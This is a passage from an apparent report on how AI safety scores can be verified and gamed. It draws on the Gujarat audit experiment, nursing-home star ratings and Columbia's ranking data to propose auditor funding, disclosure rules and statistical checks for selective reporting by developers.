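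## Choosing and paying the verifier

A check deters false reports only if the verifier looks at the right records and is willing to publish what it finds. Suppose Developer A hires a firm to verify its safety results and gives it the five best, with their logs. The firm reruns those tests, gets similar results and confirms the average of 84.2. Its certificate is accurate, but A's average across all ten tests is 64, and the contract didn't cover the other five.

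An honest firm could issue that certificate, and a firm that suspects a gap has reasons not to ask about it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside evaluators who use a developer's non-public information usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill for access to future models, and sometimes for funding. Some of these researchers work for evaluators, which would gain from more demand for audits, but they also know such contracts at first hand.

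### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Honest verifiers may judge the same record differently. Suppose three of them would give A's ten tests averages of 60, 64 and 68, because some mark borderline answers more strictly than others. A will choose the third if it can. Unlike a lucky test run, a lenient verifier will probably help A again next year, so A keeps its four-point gain over the middle score. A may not have to hire all three to learn which is most lenient, because it can look at the marks they gave other developers.

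If developers can shop for a lenient verifier, the strictest one loses clients until it relaxes its standards or leaves the market. A scorer can expose this shopping by requiring developers to name every verifier that had access to the model, including any whose report they didn't use. Some system cards currently don't name the outside evaluators.

Credit ratings have the same problem, because a company that issues bonds often chooses and pays the agency that rates them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of this. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that the team monitoring existing ratings at one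 agency judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. These comparisons suggest that payment affects ratings, but other differences between the agencies or teams could also explain the results.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat on who picks and pays the auditor. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires an auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution.

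Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors presumably didn't take all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed qualified staff and a new licence every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

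The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
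4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system so the researchers could compare the two groups.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid from the pool |
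|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found 59% above it. So many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit that Duflo and colleagues conclude the auditors made up data. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the change. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked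 under the new one.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mainly because they released less water pollution. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, since only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution much. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases when a plant was more than ten times over the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than 50% over. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. It fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

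The reform did nothing about missing reports. Roughly 30% of plants under each system submitted no audit in a given year, and there were signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants withheld theirs. A scorer who appoints honest verifiers still needs a strict rule for missing results.

### What the experiment could not separate

Since all the plants under the new system got the whole package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business despite the checks. And if the fee were too low, even an assigned auditor couldn't afford to take the measurements.

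There is some evidence on two parts of the scheme, pay for accuracy and repeat checks. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the scheme jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, although it had been falling until then. The change in pay came at the same time for every plant in the scheme, so something else could have caused the jump. Under the old system, auditors also reported more accurately when one of their client plants had recently had a repeat check. This is tentative evidence that repeat checks help even when the plant still chooses and pays the auditor.

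A scorer who adopts only the central pool therefore shouldn't expect an 80% drop in false reports. Repeat checks may also be less conclusive for AI audits than for pollution readings, because a judgement about whether a company manages its risks well is harder to repeat.

### How much the verifier can see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Their cost figures are loose estimates.

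| Level | Typical access | What the audit can catch | What can still escape it | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several versions of one system, for a few weeks; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Samples of logs and partial access to model internals, for months; staff interviews | Selected favourable results; careless safety practice | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
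| 3 | All models, records and relevant staff, for years | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous access for several independent teams, with checks of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote in January 2026, they considered level 4 infeasible, and auditors had tried only level 1.

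At level 1, the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value, so A could pass by submitting only its five best results. An auditor would probably notice the selection only at level 2 or above. A score that gives credit for "an independent audit" without stating the level therefore treats very different kinds of evidence as equal. Even a level 2 auditor reproduces only a sample of the company's tests and assumes the sample is representative, so the auditor should choose it.

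The developer may refuse access to some records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw unfavourable conclusions when a developer refuses without good reason. An audit report should list every refusal so that the scorer can count the affected components as missing.

### Who appoints and pays

A contract can state that the auditor's fee doesn't depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access. At level 3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

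They list insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of funding, but recommend none of them because there is little evidence on which works best. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has reason to want accurate audits. But it cares most about losses it has insured, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that insurance suits the highly uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Customers similarly care most about harms to their own business. A levy avoids these problems, but developers still control the auditors if they control the body that spends it.

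A private scorer could run a small version of the Gujarat pool. It would charge each developer a fee for being ranked, then appoint and pay the verifiers itself. For nine developers, level 1 audits at the middle of the estimated range would cost about $4 million. Having a second verifier repeat a fifth of them in full would add about $0.8 million, bringing the total to $540,000 per developer. The scorer could scale the fee to revenue so that smaller developers can take part. It would also have to publish its accounts, because it too would depend on developers' fees.

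Developers can also pay verifiers in kind. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the state senator Jerry McNerney, OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free model use to investigate an attack on Hugging Face. The model METR used belonged to the same family as one involved in the attack. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings, but readers need to know about such help. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme for grading audits, control over the auditor and shared AI models are separate weaknesses, and this case raises questions about both.

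Personal ties matter as well. Many AI experts own shares in the companies that need auditing, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, make other team members disclose their holdings, and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers in either direction. A scorer should ask both the auditor and the developer about payments, shareholdings, shared board members and other business between them, since the developer alone may not know about them all.

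The Future of Life Institute's 2026 company survey included six questions on outside testing before release. In the resulting index, the institute credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits and recommended that Google DeepMind get an independent audit and that Meta set up a way to audit its safety framework. It also found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. A commitment to hire an auditor should count for little in a score until the developer discloses who the auditor is, what it may examine and how it is paid.

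### Who decides what becomes public

Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full audit report. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. Publishing only a summary would protect security details and trade secrets, but readers could trust it only to the extent that the auditor is independent.

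If A can read a report before deciding whether to release it, A can commission three audits and publish only the most favourable, just as it can with test runs. The scorer should accept an audit only if, before it began, A and the auditor agreed to publish its scope, assurance level, refused requests and conclusions, whatever these turned out to be. The company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft. If it fixes a problem before publication, the report should still describe what the auditor originally found.

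Readers also need to know whether the company removed anything important. In one case, METR read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Such a check costs little and doesn't reveal the redacted material. AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluators, covers disclosure of the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and limits on access and publication.

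### What the laws require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of advanced AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer therefore picks the auditor and presumably pays it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

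Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so the publicity may matter more than the fine.

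The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions requirements to publish audit results, but no requirement to publish the whole report. A scorer should therefore treat a published version as a summary unless the auditor confirms that it is complete. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a step from documents written by developers to independent verification, but the law also requires developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. A vague framework gives the auditor fewer specific promises to test.

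California chose a voluntary verification system. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, states that verification organisations will need suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. The state must certify such organisations by January 2028. A second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Under both laws, the state sets standards for verifiers and lists or certifies them, but it doesn't appear to assign them to developers, so developers presumably choose and pay their own. These sources mention no duty to publish results in full.

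The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but developers that sign it are presumed to comply with the EU AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must undergo independent outside evaluations, including after release, as far as they can find qualified assessors. Since signatories have to find the assessors, developers again choose who evaluates them. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so scorers can't rely on it as they could on a legal duty.

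### Whether developers can go on paying

Companies in many industries pay for their own audits and product tests, so a developer's payment alone is not enough reason to dismiss an audit. Defenders of this arrangement can argue that it works if the auditor has enough to lose from a false report.

Suppose a verifier has n equally valuable clients. If it publishes a bad finding about one of them, it loses that client with probability p. If it hides the finding, a repeat check exposes it with probability q, and it then loses its licence and all n clients. Honesty pays if

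qn > p

With p at 50% and q at 20%, a verifier with one client does better by hiding the finding, but one with three or more does better by publishing it. This supports the advice that no single client should provide a large share of a verifier's income. But if other clients also leave a verifier that has been strict with one of them, it could lose most of its business by publishing, however many clients it has.

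False reports were common under Gujarat's old system even though auditors could lose their licences for them, which suggests that licensing alone is not enough. Reporting improved after repeat checks at plants that still chose their own auditors. This suggests that such checks could make developer-paid audits more reliable, though nobody has tested this for AI audits.

Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to do this checking, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. An AI version could set standards, give a second auditor the same access to repeat an audit, and withdraw the accreditation of auditors that perform badly. Its board would need significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries, or it could end up serving the industries it oversees.

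Liability can help too, but it may discourage honest auditors. An AI developer that is much richer than its auditor could sue over an accurate report that hurt its share price, and an auditor that fears this may turn down the riskiest companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors that act in good faith and follow good practice. This protection has to be narrow enough that auditors can still be liable for careless or false reports.

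### Finding enough verifiers

All of these arrangements need qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in safety evaluations of advanced AI employ only a few hundred people full time for this work. They estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, has 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff.

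This makes the usual independence rules hard to meet. Other industries often limit the income from one client to 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. If a verifier worked only for the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index and earned the same from each, each would provide 11% of its income, which is over the stricter limit. The verifier could also do other work, but consulting for the same companies would create new conflicts of interest.

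Random assignment is also less useful with few verifiers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more firms wanted to join than the scheme needed. If only two organisations can assess whether a model helps people build biological weapons, a developer can predict its verifier fairly well, and one of the two may already work for it. A scorer could appoint a lead auditor with no ties to the developer and let it hire specialists for particular tests, as long as the lead auditor sets the scope and signs the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the necessary skills.

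Requiring audits of every developer too soon could lead verifiers to rush them and do them poorly. Until there are more verifiers, a scorer can use independently appointed ones for the most dangerous capabilities and for the claim that a developer's record is complete. For less important parts of the score, it can accept checks paid for by the developer if it labels them as developer-paid.

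## Checking whether a score already in use has been gamed

Many scores went into use without a fixed list of tests, numbered runs or an independent verifier. People who rely on such a score can still look for signs of gaming, often in public data. Each check below can raise a false alarm, so the scorer has to rule out honest causes before accusing anyone.

| Check | Data it needs | What it cannot show |
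|---|---|---|
| Compare self-reported components with measured ones | Both kinds of result for the same developers and period | Whether a gap comes from lying, selection or different settings |
| Look for results bunched just above a threshold | Dozens of exact, unrounded results | Which developers cheated |
| Rerun a random sample of tests | The exact model version and settings | What the developer knew when it reported |
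| Trace tests that disappear between releases | Every earlier system card | Tests that the developer never reported |
| Recompute the score under other rules | The result and weight of every component | Whether anyone exploited the rules |
| Compare scores with later incidents | Incidents per developer, and how widely people used its models | Modest differences in safety, while serious incidents are rare |

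### Comparing self-reported results with measured ones

The star ratings of US nursing homes combine inspection results with evidence the homes report themselves. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, gives each home one to five stars. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) explains the formula. The rating starts with the stars a home earns in an on-site inspection. The home then reports its staffing and its quality measures, which are statistics about residents' care. Each of these two areas adds a star to the overall rating if it earns five stars and removes one if it earns only one. A home that gets three stars from the inspectors can therefore reach five through its own figures.

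Homes have a financial reason to game their star ratings. Among 1,219 Californian homes, those with three stars overall made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day, while those with five stars made $16.88. For a full home of average size (87 residents), the difference is about $200,000 a year, though better homes may also be more profitable for other reasons.

Between 2009 and 2013, the share of nursing homes with four or five stars rose from about 40% to 60% for self-reported quality measures and from 35% to 55% overall, while inspection ratings didn't change. This looks suspicious, but a scorer should first check whether the agency awards inspection stars on a curve. If it does, the share of homes at each level stays the same however much care improves.

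Han and colleagues therefore looked at individual homes. If self-reports were accurate, homes that reported good staffing and quality should also have done well in inspections. The correlation between self-reported ratings and inspection results in the same year was only about 0.2. With the next year's inspection, it was slightly negative (−0.094), so the reported improvements didn't show up there either.

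A low correlation can also occur without gaming, because the components may measure different things. The two self-reported areas had a correlation of only about 0.2 with each other, which exaggeration alone would hardly explain. Han and colleagues also found that homes with more to gain financially were more likely to gain stars, but this result is partly due to how they calculated the incentive. They based it on the inspection rating, so a home with five inspection stars had an incentive of zero and also could not gain any more stars.

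To estimate how many nursing homes exaggerated, the researchers first picked out 1,345 yearly records that they considered honest. In these, self-reporting hadn't raised the overall rating, and the home had received fewer complaints than was typical for its self-reported level. They used these records to predict the highest rating that each of the other 3,033 could plausibly have earned. The actual rating was higher in 184 cases, or 6.07%, and a less cautious margin of error raised this to 12.5%. The published study, *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018), put the range at 6% to 8.5% of facilities, according to HealthExec's *How nursing homes may be gaming Medicare star ratings*.

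These figures are better for choosing which homes to inspect than for accusing any of them of cheating. The "honest" group excludes every home whose own figures raised its rating, so a home that earned its extra star through excellent staffing may look as if it cheated. The study also found that larger homes were more likely to exaggerate. But it seems to have counted complaints without adjusting for size, which would make it harder for a large home to qualify as honest.

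Checking reports against other records can resolve some of these doubts. From late 2014, CMS announced reforms that included adding payroll information to nursing homes' staffing reports. If a home reports more nursing hours than it paid for, it has to explain the difference, such as with invoices for agency nurses. A resident who breaks a hip in a fall usually goes to hospital, and the hospital bills an insurer. An auditor can compare those bills with the falls the home reported, after excluding falls that happened elsewhere. Similarly, an AI developer that claims to have run a three-month trial with outside experts should have invoices from them.

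### How a professor checked Columbia's figures

Public records may be enough for this kind of check. In early 2022, Columbia University was second in the *U.S. News* ranking of American universities, which relies heavily on figures that universities supply. *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (Thaddeus, 2022), by a Columbia mathematics professor, compared what the university had told *U.S. News* with what it had published or filed elsewhere.

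| | Columbia's figure in the ranking | Thaddeus's figure from other records |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% |
| Classes with 50 or more students | 8.9% | 10.6–12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | 96% at most |
| Faculty who work full time | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 6 | 8–11 |

His treatment of class sizes is a good model for a scorer. He took enrolments from Columbia's online course directory, but the ranking counts only classes with at least one undergraduate, and the directory doesn't show which those are. He therefore calculated the share of small classes twice, first assuming that none of the 939 graduate-level classes in doubt had an undergraduate, then assuming that all of them did. Neither result was anywhere near 82.5%, so uncertainty about which classes to count couldn't explain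 the gap.

Thaddeus checked the faculty figures Columbia had given *U.S. News* against those it had filed with the federal government. Both sets showed about 1,600 full-time members, but Columbia had reported 173 part-time members to *U.S. News* and 1,662 to the government. The ranking leaves out a few groups, such as replacements for professors on sabbatical, but Thaddeus thought they were too small to account for the difference.

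All the discrepancies favoured Columbia. If honest mistakes are equally likely to go either way, four independent ones would all favour the university one time in 16. This is some evidence that the mistakes weren't honest, though someone who looks for flattering errors will tend to find them. The student-faculty ratio is the weakest evidence against Columbia in particular, because all the top ten universities seemed to leave out graduate students in the same way.

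According to the local news site I Love the Upper West Side (2022), *U.S. News* asked Columbia University in March 2022 to substantiate its data and later removed the university from its ranking. Columbia conceded in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* that its figures for class size and faculty degrees had relied on "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies". This confirms that some of the figures were wrong, but not that anyone inflated them on purpose.

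An AI scorer can compare a developer's results with those that outsiders got on the same test. *Evaluation Cards* found that differences are common, and many come from test settings. The direction of the gap helps the scorer interpret it. A developer knows how to get the best out of its own model, so it may honestly report higher scores than an outsider does on ordinary ability tests. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the same expertise should make the model look more dangerous, so it can't explain why a developer's result is lower than an outsider's. The developer may still have tested with safeguards on, which the scorer should ask about.

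### Looking for results just above a threshold

A small exaggeration makes the most difference near a pass mark or grade boundary, so manipulated results tend to cluster just on the favourable side of it, as the auditors' readings did in Gujarat.

Suppose a scorer has 200 test results, and 20 of them lie within five points of a pass mark of 80. If the pass mark has no effect, about ten should be on each side. By chance, 16 or more of the 20 would be above the mark less than 1% of the time. The check is useless for a ranking of nine companies, because if three of them are close to the boundary, all three will be above it by luck one time in eight.

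Results can also cluster just above a threshold without gaming. A developer whose model scores 78 may improve it until it passes and then work on something else. The scorer can learn more from how results change when the threshold moves. *Under pressure*, a study of US nursing homes, examined a change in the nursing hours required for each star rating. After the change, homes at risk of losing a star tended to report more staff. Because they might have hired more nurses, the study also examined whether care had improved. Its subtitle refers to "inaccurate self-reporting".

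An AI scorer could move a boundary at short notice and check whether the results in developers' next reports move with it. If they do within a week, retraining is an unlikely explanation. Developers may still have found a better setting or added a filter, so the scorer should ask those whose results moved what they changed, and rerun their tests.

### Rerunning a random sample

Rerunning one test provides little evidence, so the scorer should compare averages across several tests. If it reruns 20 of a developer's 100-question tests and the developer reported honestly, the average difference from the reported results should be within about 2.5 points of zero 95% of the time. If the developer reported the best of ten results for each test, the average difference would be more than 5 points.

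The sample has to come from all the tests that the developer could have reported, because rerunning only the five that Developer A published would confirm its results. The five it left out average 43.8. If the scorer runs three of the ten tests at random, it has a 92% chance of including at least one that A left out. A large gap between the reported and unreported results is a sign of selection, though A may have been unable to run the harder tests and so never saw its bad results.

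Before blaming the developer for a gap, the scorer should check its own set-up by rerunning a model that hasn't changed, such as an open-weight model whose files it has kept. If that model's result has changed too, something about the test is different, perhaps the software or the AI judge that marks the answers. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the scorer also needs access to the original version, because the developer may have improved the model since it reported, and the rerun would then confirm a figure that was too high at the time.

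### Tracing tests that disappear

This check uses the developer's old system cards. The scorer lists the tests reported for each release, notes which ones are missing from the newest card, and looks at how the previous model did on those tests.

Suppose A's previous card reported all ten tests and its new card leaves out the five with the worst previous results. If A had dropped five tests at random, it would have dropped these five only once in 252 times. That would justify asking A for the missing results, but gaming isn't the only possible explanation. The five tests might, for example, share a fault or depend on a supplier that has closed.

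The most common innocent reason for dropping a test is that it has become too easy. For a refusal test, the scorer can check this by looking for a high score on the old card. This is harder for a test of dangerous capabilities, where full marks are a very bad safety result. A developer might drop such a test because it is outdated or because it wants to hide the result. The scorer should then check what replaced the test. If a harder test did, the developer should also report on the new card that the model had reached the top of the old test.

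### When the score itself has changed

Scorers change their tests too, which makes trends hard to interpret. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about topics such as training data, risks and how people use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the index's first three editions.

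| Edition | Average score | Companies | Source of the evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Researchers searched for public information | The original 100 |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Every company submitted a report | The same 100 |
| December 2025 | 40.69 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

The eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average, so the choice of companies was not the main cause of the 21-point rise in 2024. Much of the rise came from the new reports, in which companies published information on an average of 16.6 indicators for the first time. For a transparency score, this is a real improvement, because it measures disclosure. If the index were part of a safety score, the same reports would raise that score without making any model safer.

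Wan and colleagues may be right that transparency deteriorated in 2025, but the fall in the average score isn't enough to show it, because the indicators, the companies and the source of the evidence all changed at the same time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for almost any description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for.

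Scores also seem to depend on who wrote the report. In 2025, the companies that wrote their own averaged about 54, while the six whose reports the researchers prepared averaged about 25. This may be because more open companies are more willing to write a report. But all the companies could respond to their first scores, and these exchanges raised the final scores by 9.7 points on average, which suggests that a company's effort makes a large difference. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. Meta's score fell by 29 points even though it submitted a report both times, so missing reports can't explain all of the declines.

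Individual disclosures are easier to compare than averages. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025, so users lost information regardless of any changes to the scoring rules. One could also compare all the companies on the nine unchanged indicators, but then a single answer would move a company's score by 11 points.

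None of this is evidence of whether companies gamed the index. A scorer who wants to be able to tell should use both the old and new indicators for one edition. It should also compile reports itself for a few of the companies that submit their own, to find out how much a company gains by writing its own report.

### Recomputing the score under other rules

If the component results are public, anyone can test how much a ranking depends on the scorer's choices. One way is to draw the weights at random many times, with every way of splitting 100% among the components equally likely, and count how often one developer outscores another.

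| Evidence about A | How often A beats B, which got 70 on every test |
|---|---|
| All ten results | 22% of weightings |
| Best five, missing results ignored | 100% |
| Best five, missing results counted as zero | about 1% |

In this example, the rule for missing results matters far more than the weights. A buyer who saw only the second row would think A's lead was completely secure. The check shows where a score could be gamed, but A would get the same figures if it had run only five tests for honest reasons.

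How a measure is defined can matter as much as its weight. The *U.S. News* ranking gave graduation rates 22.6% of the total weight and calculated them without students who had transferred from another university. More than 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates in autumn 2020 were transfer students. Columbia's six-year graduation rate was 96% without them, which put it in 6th place on that measure. Including them would have lowered the rate to 92% and moved Columbia to 26th. Thaddeus found nothing inaccurate in these figures. Columbia had followed the ranking's rules, which excluded a group with a lower graduation rate.

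Columbia fell from 2nd place to 18th when *U.S. News* put it back in the ranking. According to The Daily Beast, the publisher had used federal data and its own survey of universities, and had filled the remaining gaps with "assigned competitive set values". So the fall reflects both a correction of Columbia's figures and a new rule for missing ones. Fortune (2022) quotes Thaddeus as calling it ridiculous to conclude that Columbia was the 18th best American university. A scorer that corrects a gamed score should publish the effect of the corrected figures separately from the effect of any new rule for missing ones.

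### Comparing scores with later incidents

If a safety score measures safety, developers with high scores should later have fewer serious incidents for the same amount of use. Han and colleagues ran a similar test on nursing homes, using complaints that California collected about each home over the same years. The table gives the average number of complaints for homes with at least three stars on both ratings.

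| Inspectors' rating | Overall rating: 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stars | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 stars | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 5 stars | 6.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Homes with five stars overall had 4.1 complaints on average if the inspectors had given them three stars, but only 2.4 if the inspectors had given them five. The inspection rating thus contained information that the overall rating had lost. (The 6.7 comes from only a handful of homes.)

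Han and colleagues also argue that the extra stars from self-reporting meant nothing, because complaints didn't differ significantly among homes with the same inspection rating. This holds for most levels, but among homes with four inspection stars, those that rose to five had significantly fewer complaints, so some of those extra stars may have been deserved. Using complaints as the test also somewhat favours the inspectors, because CMS had already counted some of the complaints in its ratings, and a complaint can't fairly test a score that already includes it.

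AI scorers have much less data. With nine companies, the correlation between scores and incident rates must be at least 0.67 in size to differ significantly from zero. Comparing two companies is no easier. Suppose one developer averages one serious incident a year and another averages two. In 39% of years, the safer developer will have at least as many incidents as the other by chance.

Incident counts are also biased in ways that can reverse the result. A popular model will be involved in more incidents than an obscure one, and a developer that monitors its users carefully will find more of them. The scorer needs to know how much each model is used, and should prefer incidents discovered by outsiders to those reported by developers. It can also count less serious failures, which are more common, but these may have different causes from the catastrophes that the score is meant to warn about.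 For now, incident counts aren't good evidence that a score has been gamed when the two don't correlate, or that it works when they correlate well for one year.

### Trying to game the score before launch

Before launch, a scorer can look for loopholes by taking a system that it knows to be unsafe, such as an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and hiring a team to get that system the highest score possible. The team gets the published rules and may do anything a developer could do, such as choosing tests, repeating them, claiming exemptions and writing documents, except change the model or, at first, make false statements. The scorer pays the team for every point above the system's honest score.

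Suppose the unsafe system is Developer A's and a model needs 70 points to pass. As before, picking the best of ten runs raises a test score by about 6.2 points.

| Rules | Honest score | Highest score reached | How the team does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all reported results, with at least five tests | 64 | 90.4 | Leaves out the worst five and reports the best of ten runs on the others |
| Count missing results as zero, but let developers decide which tests apply | 64 | 90.4 | Declares the worst five not applicable and repeats the others |
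| Same, but the scorer decides which tests apply | 64 | 70.2 | Reports the best of ten runs on all ten tests |
| Same, with fixed settings and one official run per test | 64 | about 64 | Finds nothing that works |
| Same, with the total capped at 30 if a critical test scores below 30 | 30 | 30 | Cannot hide the 14, which is on a critical test |

The second version of the rules is no harder to beat than the first, though it looks much stricter. The third removes most of the gain, but A still passes by 0.2 points. The fourth stops the team from raising the score, but the 14 still doesn't show in the 64, so the last version adds a cap.

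The team should then get permission to submit false results and forged documents, mixed in with honest submissions so that the graders and verifiers don't know which are which. The scorer records what share of the false submissions the graders and verifiers catch, and uses that rate instead of an assumed one when it sets the penalty for a false report.

The highest score the team reaches is a lower bound on what gaming can achieve, because a company with more money and several years to study the rules may find tricks that a small team missed in two weeks. The team can show what a developer would gain by training its model on the tests only if the scorer allows such training in a separate round. The scorer should repeat the exercise whenever it changes the rules, and keep the successful tricks secret until they no longer work.

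It should also try each version of the rules on an honest developer. Under the fourth version, the honest Developer C gets only 35 because it can afford just five of the ten tests, while the unsafe Developer A gets 64. If the scorer pays for C's other five tests, C gets 70 and passes.
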